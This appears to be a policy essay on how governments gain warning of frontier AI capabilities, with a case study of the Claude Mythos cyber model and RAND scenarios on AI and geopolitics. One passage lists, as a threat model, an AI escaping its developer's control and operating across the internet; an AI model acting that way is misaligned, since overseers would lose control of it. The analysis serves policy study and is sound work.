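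Governments can also lose access to models before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). British testers can still try a model once it is on sale, but they lose the chance to examine it before release. They don't need permission to test Moonshot's Kimi K3, because anyone can download its weights. The British government could therefore know more about a Chinese open model than about the newest American ones.

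A government can make access for testing compulsory and still leave enforcement to a different agency. The best argument for keeping testing voluntary is that a company will show more to people who can't punish it. If every awkward result could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would limit what the testers saw. That is a good reason to keep testers apart from regulators, but it doesn't justify letting a company refuse a test.

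The testers' findings may not be shared widely either. La Nación reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing. A White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Some critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the findings, while others think being closer to the president will give the centre more influence. Both could happen, and the president's staff might learn more about frontier AI while Congress, allied governments and the public learn less.

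### The classified cyber benchmark

The White House order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate arrangement for models that are unusually good at hacking. It works in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency develop a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. A developer that thinks a model might cross the threshold can ask the government to assess it, even during development.
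3. The director of the NSA decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and the two sides choose who those early partners will be. The aim is to let the operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences first.

SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that an earlier draft of the order provided for access up to 90 days ahead. The shorter period of up to 30 days ends when the first trusted partners receive the model. The public may not receive it until some time later, so the government could have access more than 30 days before public release. But "up to 30 days" also allows for one day or none, and the order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance.

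Classifying the test makes sense because, if it were public, companies could train their models to pass or fail it, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Secrecy about the rest of the arrangement is harder to defend. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling anyone. CBS News reported in September that the White House had finished the framework by early August but had not published it, and that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose results or participants. The public only knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Altman said so. Officials could publish a list of participants without revealing anything useful to attackers.

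The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not detect a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens, or one that had started to do much of its developer's research.

### What the law makes companies disclose

The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act against such models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent one set of requests about safety, asking how companies protected their models, whether independent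 outsiders evaluated them, and how the companies monitored them after release. The other set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission has not named the recipients of either set.

Lawyers describe the requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but adds that they were less simple than that suggests. The distinction could matter because, for some AI systems under the Act, a company need not answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission require documents and fine a company if they are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Either way, a company that lies risks a fine, which a voluntary arrangement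 cannot impose.

A written answer is still the company's own account, and officials get answers only to the questions they think to ask. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays reporting by Heise, says the Commission is building secure test environments so that it need not rely on companies' own accounts, and that it can restrict or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission also has help in understanding what it receives. A scientific panel of 60 experts makes recommendations, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but in practice the EU has most influence over companies that want European customers, and much less over a model that its maker uses only for research in California.

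Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to describe the safeguards on new models when they release them. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to disclose their safety plans, and both laws require incident reports. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits of whether companies do what they have promised.

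Under these laws, officials learn more about a company's procedures than about its models. An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test in its plan, but that gives little assurance if the plan was weak. The summaries of internal risks go to a state office that has no classified intelligence to compare them with. CSET proposes requiring companies to publish enough evidence from their tests for outside experts to reach their own conclusions, and to disclose who has access to the most powerful abilities, such as hacking. It also proposes a secure line for whistleblowers, because existing protections mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and much of what worries AI company employees isn't illegal. Employees could use the line to tell officials about a model that the company has chosen not to disclose.

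### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, see how staff use it and ask them questions. This is the only arrangement in use that gives outsiders a continuous view of research progress and internal deployment, since a two-week visit before a release is too short to show a trend.

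Company control weakens embedded evaluation. AI companies can limit what evaluators see or stop working with them, La Nación reports. American regulators also station examiners inside the largest banks, but the banks can't remove them. Embedded evaluators also don't work for the government, and officials learn only what the agreement with the company allows the evaluators to pass on. Evaluators who spend months at a company may start to share the staff's assumptions, though an evaluation organisation can reduce that risk by rotating them.

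Logan Koepke of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn asks what role is left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. Part of the answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge and compare all the companies. They also answer to the public, at least when they publish. A state would get more from embedded evaluators if the law guaranteed their access and required them to report certain findings to a public body.

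### An early-warning hub

Information about a dangerous AI ability is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes a government office that would collect this information and pass it on. The proposal divides the work among finders, who discover what a model can do; a coordinator, who sorts the reports; and defenders, who respond.

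In the paper's example, a company finds that a model still in development can discover and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. The company tells the coordinator, who alerts the civilian cyber-defence agency. The agency confirms that the model can find certain flaws in old systems, then signs a contract with the developer and the operators of critical infrastructure to find and patch those flaws before anyone exploits them. The paper estimates 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies. Reporting would be compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

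The paper was written while President Biden's executive order required developers to report to the Commerce Department, and it warned that the next administration might overturn the order. Trump revoked it in January 2025. His June 2026 order created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that covers part of the same ground, but it coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, so a company that discovered a dangerous biological capability in its model would still need to work out whom to notify.

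To protect trade secrets, the proposal would exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests and shield companies from some legal liability. Leaks are a more serious objection, because a coordinator that held every developer's most alarming results would attract spies. However, it would receive test results, a description of safeguards and details of the computing power used, not the model itself. A thief would learn what was possible and perhaps which company to target next, which would be harmful, but much less so than the theft of the model's weights. The coordinator would mainly miss abilities that nobody has found, because companies can't report what they haven't tested for.

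### Progress in rival countries

The US government can't compel a laboratory in Beijing to share information, so it relies on what Chinese companies publish, what it knows about their chips, and what spies can find out.

Governments get their firmest evidence from models whose weights are published, because foreign testers can run them as often as they like. The American testing centre has evaluated DeepSeek V4, among others. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, most of which are Chinese, trail the frontier by about four months. The estimate compares release dates, so China's real lag behind the United States also depends on how long companies in each country hold their models before release, which outsiders do not know. China would be seven months behind if American companies held their models for three months and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, but one month behind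 if the delays were reversed.

A model's test score may also mislead governments about how the model became so good. A developer can catch up on many tests by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, even if it could not advance the frontier on its own. The lag in scores also doesn't show how many people can use a model at once, or whether an army is using it.

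A company's chips set a rough upper limit on the size of the models it can train. If a company runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second, at 40% of full speed for 90 days, they can perform about 3 × 10^26 calculations, roughly 30 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An analyst can use this figure to estimate the largest model the company could have trained in that time, but cannot tell whether it trained one or how skilfully. The number of chips is also uncertain. According to The Future Society, a non-profit that promotes ways to verify AI commitments, no US agency can confirm where the most powerful chips are or what is running on them.

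Intelligence services can look for what isn't public, such as unreleased models and government plans. In a June memorandum, Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritise foreign AI, from chips and data to models and their uses, and the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. Secret intelligence is often fragmentary, and a government that relies on it can rarely show its evidence to the public or to a sceptical ally. Smaller countries may have to accept the US assessment or do without one.

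Foreign governments may soon have less evidence of how far China lags in AI. If China adopts its proposed export ban, its companies could keep their best models at home and release weaker ones abroad. Some have already begun to scale back the hacking abilities of their models. Foreign testers would then measure a growing lag even if China were catching up.

The EU's August requests also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab 48, so a developer that wants to sell in Europe may have to describe its safety practices to the Commission. A developer that serves only Chinese customers, or only the Chinese army, can ignore the request.

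## Why warnings do not always lead to action

Even a government with excellent tests and good spies would have to decide what to do with what it learned. Strategic warning is notice of a major threat or change, given early enough to act on. For more than sixty years, historians and political scientists have studied why governments that had such notice still let an enemy surprise them. Nearly all their cases are military attacks, which are very different from an AI company's product announcement because attackers try to hide their plans. But officials who receive either kind of warning face much the same choice about whether to pay now for protection against a loss that may never come.

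### Signals, noise and disbelief

In 1941 several American agencies held pieces of evidence about Japan's plans. Wohlstetter traced these pieces in *Pearl Harbor*, a 1962 study that founded the field. Some were lost among signs that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them. Nobody at the centre put the pieces together. Wohlstetter called the relevant evidence "signals" and everything that distracted from it "noise". Noise could be accurate. Japan did advance southward that December, so an analyst who predicted it would have been right and could still have missed the attack on Hawaii.

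The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the book's foreword, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). His list of ways governments get caught out includes dangers everyone assumes somebody else is handling, decisions that drag on because officials disagree, and people who cannot rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion". In each case, the government might already have the information it needs.

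The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures of warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He applied this thesis to Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts in *Surprise Attack*. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, cites research on three cases in which American intelligence gave clear warning: the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The presidents were pursuing policies that the warnings contradicted, and they largely failed to recognise the warnings.

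How much an early-warning hub like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposes would help with AI depends on why governments fail to act. It would fix much of the problem if they fail mostly because nobody assembles the evidence, but it would help much less if they fail mostly because leaders dismiss what they hear, since those leaders would ignore the hub's better reports too.

Betts also doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies could prevent such failures, because fixing one mistake can cause another. Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, officials disregarded signs of an attack because the finished assessments said war was unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, policymakers concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected the analysis. A rule that ministers should trust their analysts would have done harm in 1973 but helped in 1974. Governments could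 make either mistake with AI, by relying on a settled view that the newest model has made obsolete or by overreacting to one alarming demonstration.

### No warning, disbelief and inaction

A government can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. In a case of *no warning*, decision-makers hear nothing useful in time, either because nobody knew or because those who knew didn't pass it on. In a case of *disbelief*, they receive the warning but wrongly judge it unlikely to come true. In a case of *inaction*, they accept the warning but take adequate precautions too late or not at all. Better evaluations help with the first problem and may help with disbelief. They don't address inaction, which needs money, legal powers or a plan that officials have already agreed on.

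Observers often struggle to tell whether a government disbelieved a warning or believed it and didn't act, because a minister who privately doubts a warning may still call it serious in public. His spending is better evidence of his beliefs, but it is imperfect, since he may believe the warning and think the precaution too expensive. Governments also rarely fail completely. Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that the outcomes of warning lie on a spectrum between full success and complete failure. One part of a government can act on a warning while another doesn't believe it, as happened to some extent in Washington in 2026.

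### How likely a threat must be before it is worth acting

Whether inaction is a mistake depends on the price of acting. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and fully prevents a loss *L*, which would otherwise occur with probability *p*. A government that takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. It should therefore act when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when

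*p* > *C*/*L*.

If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, the threshold for acting is a 5% chance of the loss. Across 20 separate warnings that each have a 5% chance of coming true, a government would spend 20 by acting on all of them and lose an average of 20, in one disaster, by ignoring them. On average, 19 of the warnings would be false alarms. If each warning had a 10% chance of coming true, acting on all of them would still cost 20, but ignoring them would cost an average of 40. An official who acted every time would halve the country's expected losses but would seem alarmist, because on average 18 of the 20 warnings would be false.

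Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. The official reputedly said that worriers came to him every year with predictions of war, and that every year he denied them and "was only wrong twice". He was right about 96% of the time, but whether he gave good advice depends on *L*, the loss that preparing would have prevented. If preparing costs 1 a year and prevents a loss of 20 in each war, preparing every year would have cost 47 and ignoring the worriers 40, so his advice was slightly better. If a world war costs 100 times as much as a year's preparation, following his advice would have cost 200, compared with 47 for preparing every year.

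Few precautions prevent the whole loss. If one prevents only a fraction *e* of it, the expected benefit of acting falls to *p* × *e* × *L*, and the probability needed to justify acting rises to *C*/(*eL*). In this example, a precaution that prevents half the loss is justified only if the probability of disaster is above 10%, and one that prevents a quarter only if it is above 20%. One that prevents a twentieth has no net benefit even if the disaster is certain.

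But a partial precaution may also be much cheaper. If a measure prevents a quarter of the loss and costs a tenth as much as the full precaution, its threshold is 0.1/(0.25 × 20), or 2%. Governments should therefore take some small steps on evidence that would not justify large ones. Wohlstetter gave similar advice about Pearl Harbor. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence*, she wrote that the signs of an attack will almost certainly be ambiguous, so governments should arrange in advance actions that are right even when the signs might be false.

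### Why officials set the bar too high

The official who decides whether to act does not usually bear *C* or *L* personally, but he may be blamed if he closes a port or summons the banks and nothing happens. Let *B* be this blame, measured in the same units as *C*, and suppose that he weighs it alongside the public interest. His expected cost of acting is then *C* + (1 − *p*) × *B*, and his threshold becomes (*C* + *B*)/(*L* + *B*). The table shows the effect when *C* is 1, *L* is 20 and *B* is 4.

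| Situation | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|
| The precaution works fully and nobody blames the official | 5% |
| It prevents half the loss | 10% |
| It works fully, but others blame him for false alarms | 21% |
| It prevents half the loss and others blame him for false alarms | 36% |

In the third case, he ignores every warning of a disaster with a probability between 5% and 21%. If he received 20 warnings at 15%, he would suffer three disasters on average, at a cost of 60. Acting on all 20 warnings would cost 20.

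His superiors could correct this by also blaming him for disasters he failed to prevent. But to bring his threshold back to 5%, they would have to blame him 19 times as much for a missed disaster as for a false alarm. That may happen after a war, but it is less likely after a cyberattack, for which a dozen agencies and a software company share responsibility.

A successful precaution can also look like a false alarm. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because he has lost surprise, the prediction appears to have been wrong. Betts takes this point from the historian Avi Shlaim. An official in that position expects blame whenever he acts, even if he has prevented a catastrophe, so his threshold for acting rises to (*C* + *B*)/*L*, or 25%.

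Some reluctance is reasonable, because false alarms make people less willing to listen to the next warning. The Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. According to Betts, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues when no attack came in May, and could not persuade them in October, when he was right. A government should count this loss of credibility as part of *C*. It should also prefer quiet precautions, such as patching software, because they attract less ridicule when nothing happens.

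Blame can also stop a warning from reaching senior officials. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical study that revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must choose between alerting her principal now and waiting to learn more. Her choice depends partly on what she thinks the principal wants. If he dislikes false alarms, she may hold back a report he needed. An inquiry would then find that nobody had warned him, even though his own attitude was the reason.

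Many precautions also become less effective the longer a government waits. Suppose that in March a threat has a probability of 10%, and a precaution would fully prevent the loss. The threshold for acting is 5%, so the government should act. Instead, officials wait for better evidence until May, when the probability has risen to 15%. By then the precaution can protect at most a quarter of the systems at risk, which raises the threshold to 20%, so it is no longer worth taking even though the threat has become more likely.

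### Claude Mythos, from the first signs to the June memorandum

The best recent test of these ideas is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that could find and exploit complex software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been measuring the trend behind it for months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons like METR's, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months.

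Mythos far exceeded both trends, completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at a task length of 16 minutes. If that length had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April. Other models may have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in September, but even if the best had managed tasks four times as long, the trend would have reached less than three hours by April.

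There were also less technical signs. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese group had used Claude to automate attacks on governments and companies, according to Reporter.gr's *Στο μικροσκόπιο της Fed το AI «Mythos»*. Shortly before the launch, *Fortune* reported on a draft Anthropic post that described the new model's abilities and risks, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell. Anthropic was also talking to the government's cyber-defence agency and testing centre. Azhar's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* cites a source who said the company had briefed senior officials before the release.

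Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from the public. It gave access to about 40 technology companies and started a defensive programme, Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to warn them about the cyber risks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the meeting resulted from the government's earlier discussions with Anthropic.

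| Date | Step | Days from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates a doubling time of 8 months | 128 to 157 before |
| February 2026 | AISI shortens its estimate to 4.7 months | 38 to 65 before |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos; Bessent and Powell meet bank chiefs | 0 |
| By 11 April | Canadian officials and banks discuss Mythos | 4 at most |
| 21 May | Trump postpones an executive order on AI and cybersecurity | 44 after |
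| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order | 56 after |
| 5 June | Trump signs a national security memorandum on AI | 59 after |
| 2 August | The EU can enforce its AI Act against general-purpose models | 117 after |

In Britain, AISI tested Mythos before its release. Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By May AISI had tested a newer version, which completed that simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. The National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI to find vulnerabilities, a modest response but one that organisations can follow without waiting for a law.

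The European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models, but it could ask Anthropic questions informally. The Federal Reserve acted on the first day and the Bank of Canada took part in the Canadian talks within the week, and neither central bank needed new powers to call a meeting.

In Washington, the executive order took longer. The draft included a voluntary scheme for early access to new models. The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* reported that the national cyber director would have had 60 days to design the scheme, and that officials disagreed about how much protection the country needed. The White House had invited technology executives to the signing on 21 May, but Trump called it off. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones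 Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that a senior Trump adviser and some technology executives had opposed the order, and that the president's dislike of regulation was the main reason for the delay. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, names the adviser David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as key figures in the lobbying. Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version. The national security memorandum followed on 5 June, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

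### Which failure occurred

The US government had a warning by 7 April. It had talked to Anthropic before the announcement, and Bessent briefed the banks on the day of the announcement. But the government had no notice of how big the jump would be. AISI's trend was a better guide to the direction of change than to its size, and officials elsewhere may never have seen AISI's February estimate, which AISI describes as internal. To that extent this was a case of no warning, although no analyst could have inferred Mythos from the earlier models.

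The months before April are harder to judge. A doubling time of eight months was already enough reason to prepare. At that rate, 16-minute tasks become 45-minute tasks within a year, and at 4.7 months they become tasks of about an hour and a half. Yet Horizon notes that the Treasury had very little involvement in AI policy until Mythos. This probably best fits Schelling's category of dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, because cyber-defence agencies knew about hacking and the Treasury knew about banks, but nobody was clearly responsible for the combination. That makes it closer to inaction than disbelief, although the record would look much the same if officials had thought the trend would soon flatten.

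After 7 April, disbelief among senior officials was not the main problem. Bessent called the model's abilities a "step function change", Horizon reports. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said there was definitely urgency, according to Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay (2026), in *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*. It probably helped that Bessent could connect the threat to something he was responsible for. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that he was alarmed partly by warnings about the payment system, since banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money. That danger may have been easier for him to grasp than the results of a 32-step network simulation.

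The delay in May was therefore mostly inaction, caused by a disagreement about *C*, the cost of the precaution. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributes the delay to concern that the order could shrink America's lead over China. If Bessent put the cost at 1 and Trump put it at 4, against a loss of 20, their thresholds for acting would be 5% and 20%. If both then put the chance of a serious attack at 10%, it would be rational for Bessent to sign and for Trump to refuse. Trump's estimate of the cost seems high for a voluntary scheme, but his advisers may have expected it to become compulsory.

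### Was the alarm overstated?

A sceptic could reasonably say that the alarm was out of proportion to the evidence. Anthropic itself made the most dramatic claims, and a company gains publicity by declaring its product too dangerous to sell. AISI's simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. There were only six long hacking tasks, and AISI had timed few people on them. AISI itself says its results do not show how the models would perform against defended systems, and a bank with a security team watching its network is a much harder target.

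These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos could have brought down a major bank, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI had become much better at hacking. AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found a large jump. Its main tests limited how much text a model could process on each task, which made the models look weaker than they were. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The earlier trend also did not depend on one unusual model, since leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

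Later events don't settle whether the warning was right. Black October came about six months after the announcement and fits the warning, but the financial system did not collapse. That could mean that the threat was exaggerated, or that companies with early access to Mythos fixed the worst flaws in time. This ambiguity is the problem Shlaim described.

Even a sceptic should have approved of the bank meeting. Suppose he put the chance of a serious attack on the payment system at 1% and thought the briefing would prevent only a tenth of the damage. The meeting would still be worthwhile if the damage exceeded 1,000 times the value of the afternoon that several executives and officials spent there. The sceptic has a much better case against expensive measures such as compulsory licensing. Under the same assumptions, a measure that cost the economy $10 billion would be worthwhile only if the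 potential loss exceeded $10 trillion.

### Did the system work?

Defenders of the government's response can point out that it was very fast by the standards of most legislation. The heads of five large banks had a briefing on the first day, and a presidential order followed in eight weeks, during which AI hacking ability would have grown by only about 30% at AISI's February rate. The caution in May also had a purpose, because the government would have learned less about companies' models if the order had scared those companies away from a voluntary scheme.

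Some of the speed was luck, however. Azhar reports that most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings. Only five attended, and JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not, though his bank was a Glasswing partner. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* uses the private briefing to argue for a proper procedure. The meeting also left out thousands of smaller banks, which had no access to the model either. On 3 June, a letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) still described widespread concern about protecting infrastructure from attacks that use AI.

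Signing the order did not by itself protect anyone either, because the testing framework it called for was ready only by about early August, roughly four months after the announcement. The government could move much faster when it already had the legal power to act, as it did over Fable 5 in June.

The government had time to respond mostly because Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release. Hassett listed the delay among the steps that officials were taking, but the company had decided on it after its own tests. Anthropic could have sold Mythos to anyone on 7 April, in which case the banks would have learned of the danger on the same day that attackers got the tool. The delay could give the government only a little time, because other companies were close behind. By May, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the president had still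 not signed the order.

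## How AI and geopolitical shocks make each other worse

Claude Mythos gave officials one kind of problem, and they still took months to deal with it. A combined shock would be harder, because an AI crisis and a geopolitical crisis can each make the other more likely or more damaging. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, point out that rapid change in AI already coincides with open competition between great powers. One crisis could aggravate the other in at least four ways:

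- **Racing:** An AI advance, or a belief in one, changes how much power states expect to have, and tempts them to race, sabotage or strike early.
- **Supply cuts:** A war, a blockade or an export rule cuts off chips, energy or computing.
- **Mistaken attribution:** A government takes an autonomous agent's intrusion for an attack by a rival state.
- **Overload:** Two crises need the same few officials at once.

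Supply cuts and overload happened many times before AI mattered. But no state has openly attacked another over AI, so concern about racing rests mostly on theory and on how governments behaved in earlier arms races.

### RAND's five problems and eight futures

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. The testimony, which Mitre based on a paper with Joel Predd, sets out five problems:

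1. AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to break through an enemy's cyber-defences in a single first strike.
2. As armies adopt AGI widely, it might change the balance of power, for example by making forces easier to find or by favouring many cheap weapons over a few precise ones.
3. It might act as a "malicious mentor" that guides non-experts through making dangerous weapons.
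4. It might become an independent actor that escapes its developer's control and operates across the internet.
5. The pursuit of AGI might itself cause instability, as countries and companies race for dominance.

Racing could cause instability even if nobody ever builds AGI, because governments only have to believe that a rival is close.

Another RAND paper, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight scenarios for how such a race might end, based on existing research and 26 interviews. It sorts them by who gains and by whether AGI development is decentralised, with several actors racing closely, or centralised, with one far ahead.

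| Outcome | Decentralised development | Centralised development |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage (Chinese dominance) |
| The US and its adversaries both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

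In the coalition scenario, the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and jointly keep the best chips from their rivals. Attack and defence stay roughly in balance, so nobody gains much by striking first. In the Cold War 2 scenario, China catches up with the United States, and each tries to lock other countries into its own AI. Drones and automated cyber weapons make an accidental clash over Taiwan more likely.

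Policy can partly determine how centralised AI development becomes. Expensive training and strict chip controls favour a few developers, whereas a breakthrough that made training cheap would help many. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and transformative. They chose scenarios for their consequences rather than their likelihood, so one scenario in eight ending in war does not suggest a 12.5% chance of war.

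### How a lead in AI could tempt a rival to strike

Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that an American company announces a model that can do most of its own research.

1. China's leaders conclude that the balance of power will turn against them within a year or two.
2. They don't trust an American promise not to exploit the advantage.
3. They cut safety testing to catch up, and consider sabotaging the company or using force while they still can.
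4. American officials expect sabotage, so they hide the project and hurry too.

The political scientist James Fearon explained the problem of trust in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). A state that is about to become much stronger might promise to share its gains to avoid war, but nothing would force it to keep that promise later. Its rival may then prefer to fight now, even though war would harm both sides and both would do better with an enforceable deal.

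A state that is falling behind its rival has more reason to attack if it thinks the rival's lead is likely to become lasting dominance. Suppose that the two states dispute something worth 100, and that the one behind has an even chance of winning a war today. If war would do it damage worth 20, fighting now is worth 50 − 20, or 30. If it waits, it keeps a share worth 50 if the rival's lead fades, but gets nothing if the lead becomes lasting dominance. With *q* as the chance of dominance, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − *q*), so attacking is better only if *q* is above 40%.

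Sabotage requires much less confidence. If it causes the state a loss of 2 and halves the chance of dominance, the expected benefit is 25*q*, so the state should go ahead whenever *q* is above 8%. If sabotage also carried a one-in-ten risk of starting a war, with a loss of 20, the threshold would rise to 16%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a worried government is more likely to hack a rival's laboratory than to bomb it.

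Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because no state would bid for AI dominance if it knew its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Deterrence of this kind depends on rivals noticing the bid in time and distinguishing it from ordinary commercial work, which foreign governments find very hard when models are unreleased. A state that could not tell the difference might sabotage an ordinary project or miss a dangerous one.

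Preventive attacks can also backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, before it could produce material for a bomb, and Saddam Hussein's government then began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. An attack on a data centre could have a similar effect, since the victim would still have its researchers and probably copies of its models.

### Would a lead of a few months last?

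The temptation to strike early depends on the premise that whoever develops advanced AI first will stay ahead. For a lead of months to become lasting dominance, at least four conditions must hold: the gap must widen, rivals must be unable to copy the leader, the leader must turn better AI into military or economic power before rivals catch up, and rivals must fail to stop the leader.

The best reason to expect a widening gap is that AI can speed up AI research. Suppose a country is four months ahead of its rival, about the gap that Epoch AI estimates between the frontier and the best open models. If AI makes the leader's progress 1.9 times as fast, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, and the rival gets no such help, the lead grows by 0.9 months every month and reaches almost 15 months after a year. Under METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the lead after a year would be about 8 to 28 months.

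But the rival's own AI should start to help with research once it is good enough. If the rival follows the same path four months later, the lead never exceeds four months, though each month contains more progress than before. The lead can keep growing only if something holds the rival back. A shortage of chips is the obvious candidate, because research needs ideas as well as computing power for experiments.

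Pavel and colleagues consider it unclear whether a country has to lead in AI. A fast follower might get most of the benefits, particularly if it can copy published methods or steal a model, but it might not catch up without enough computing power. The coalition scenario assumes that technical leadership brings power.

Turning a lead in AI into power may take longer than the lead lasts. A first cyber strike would have to disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, including nuclear submarines at sea and systems with no connection to the internet. Each attack would also reveal the security flaws it used. The United States had a much longer lead in nuclear weapons, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, yet in that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

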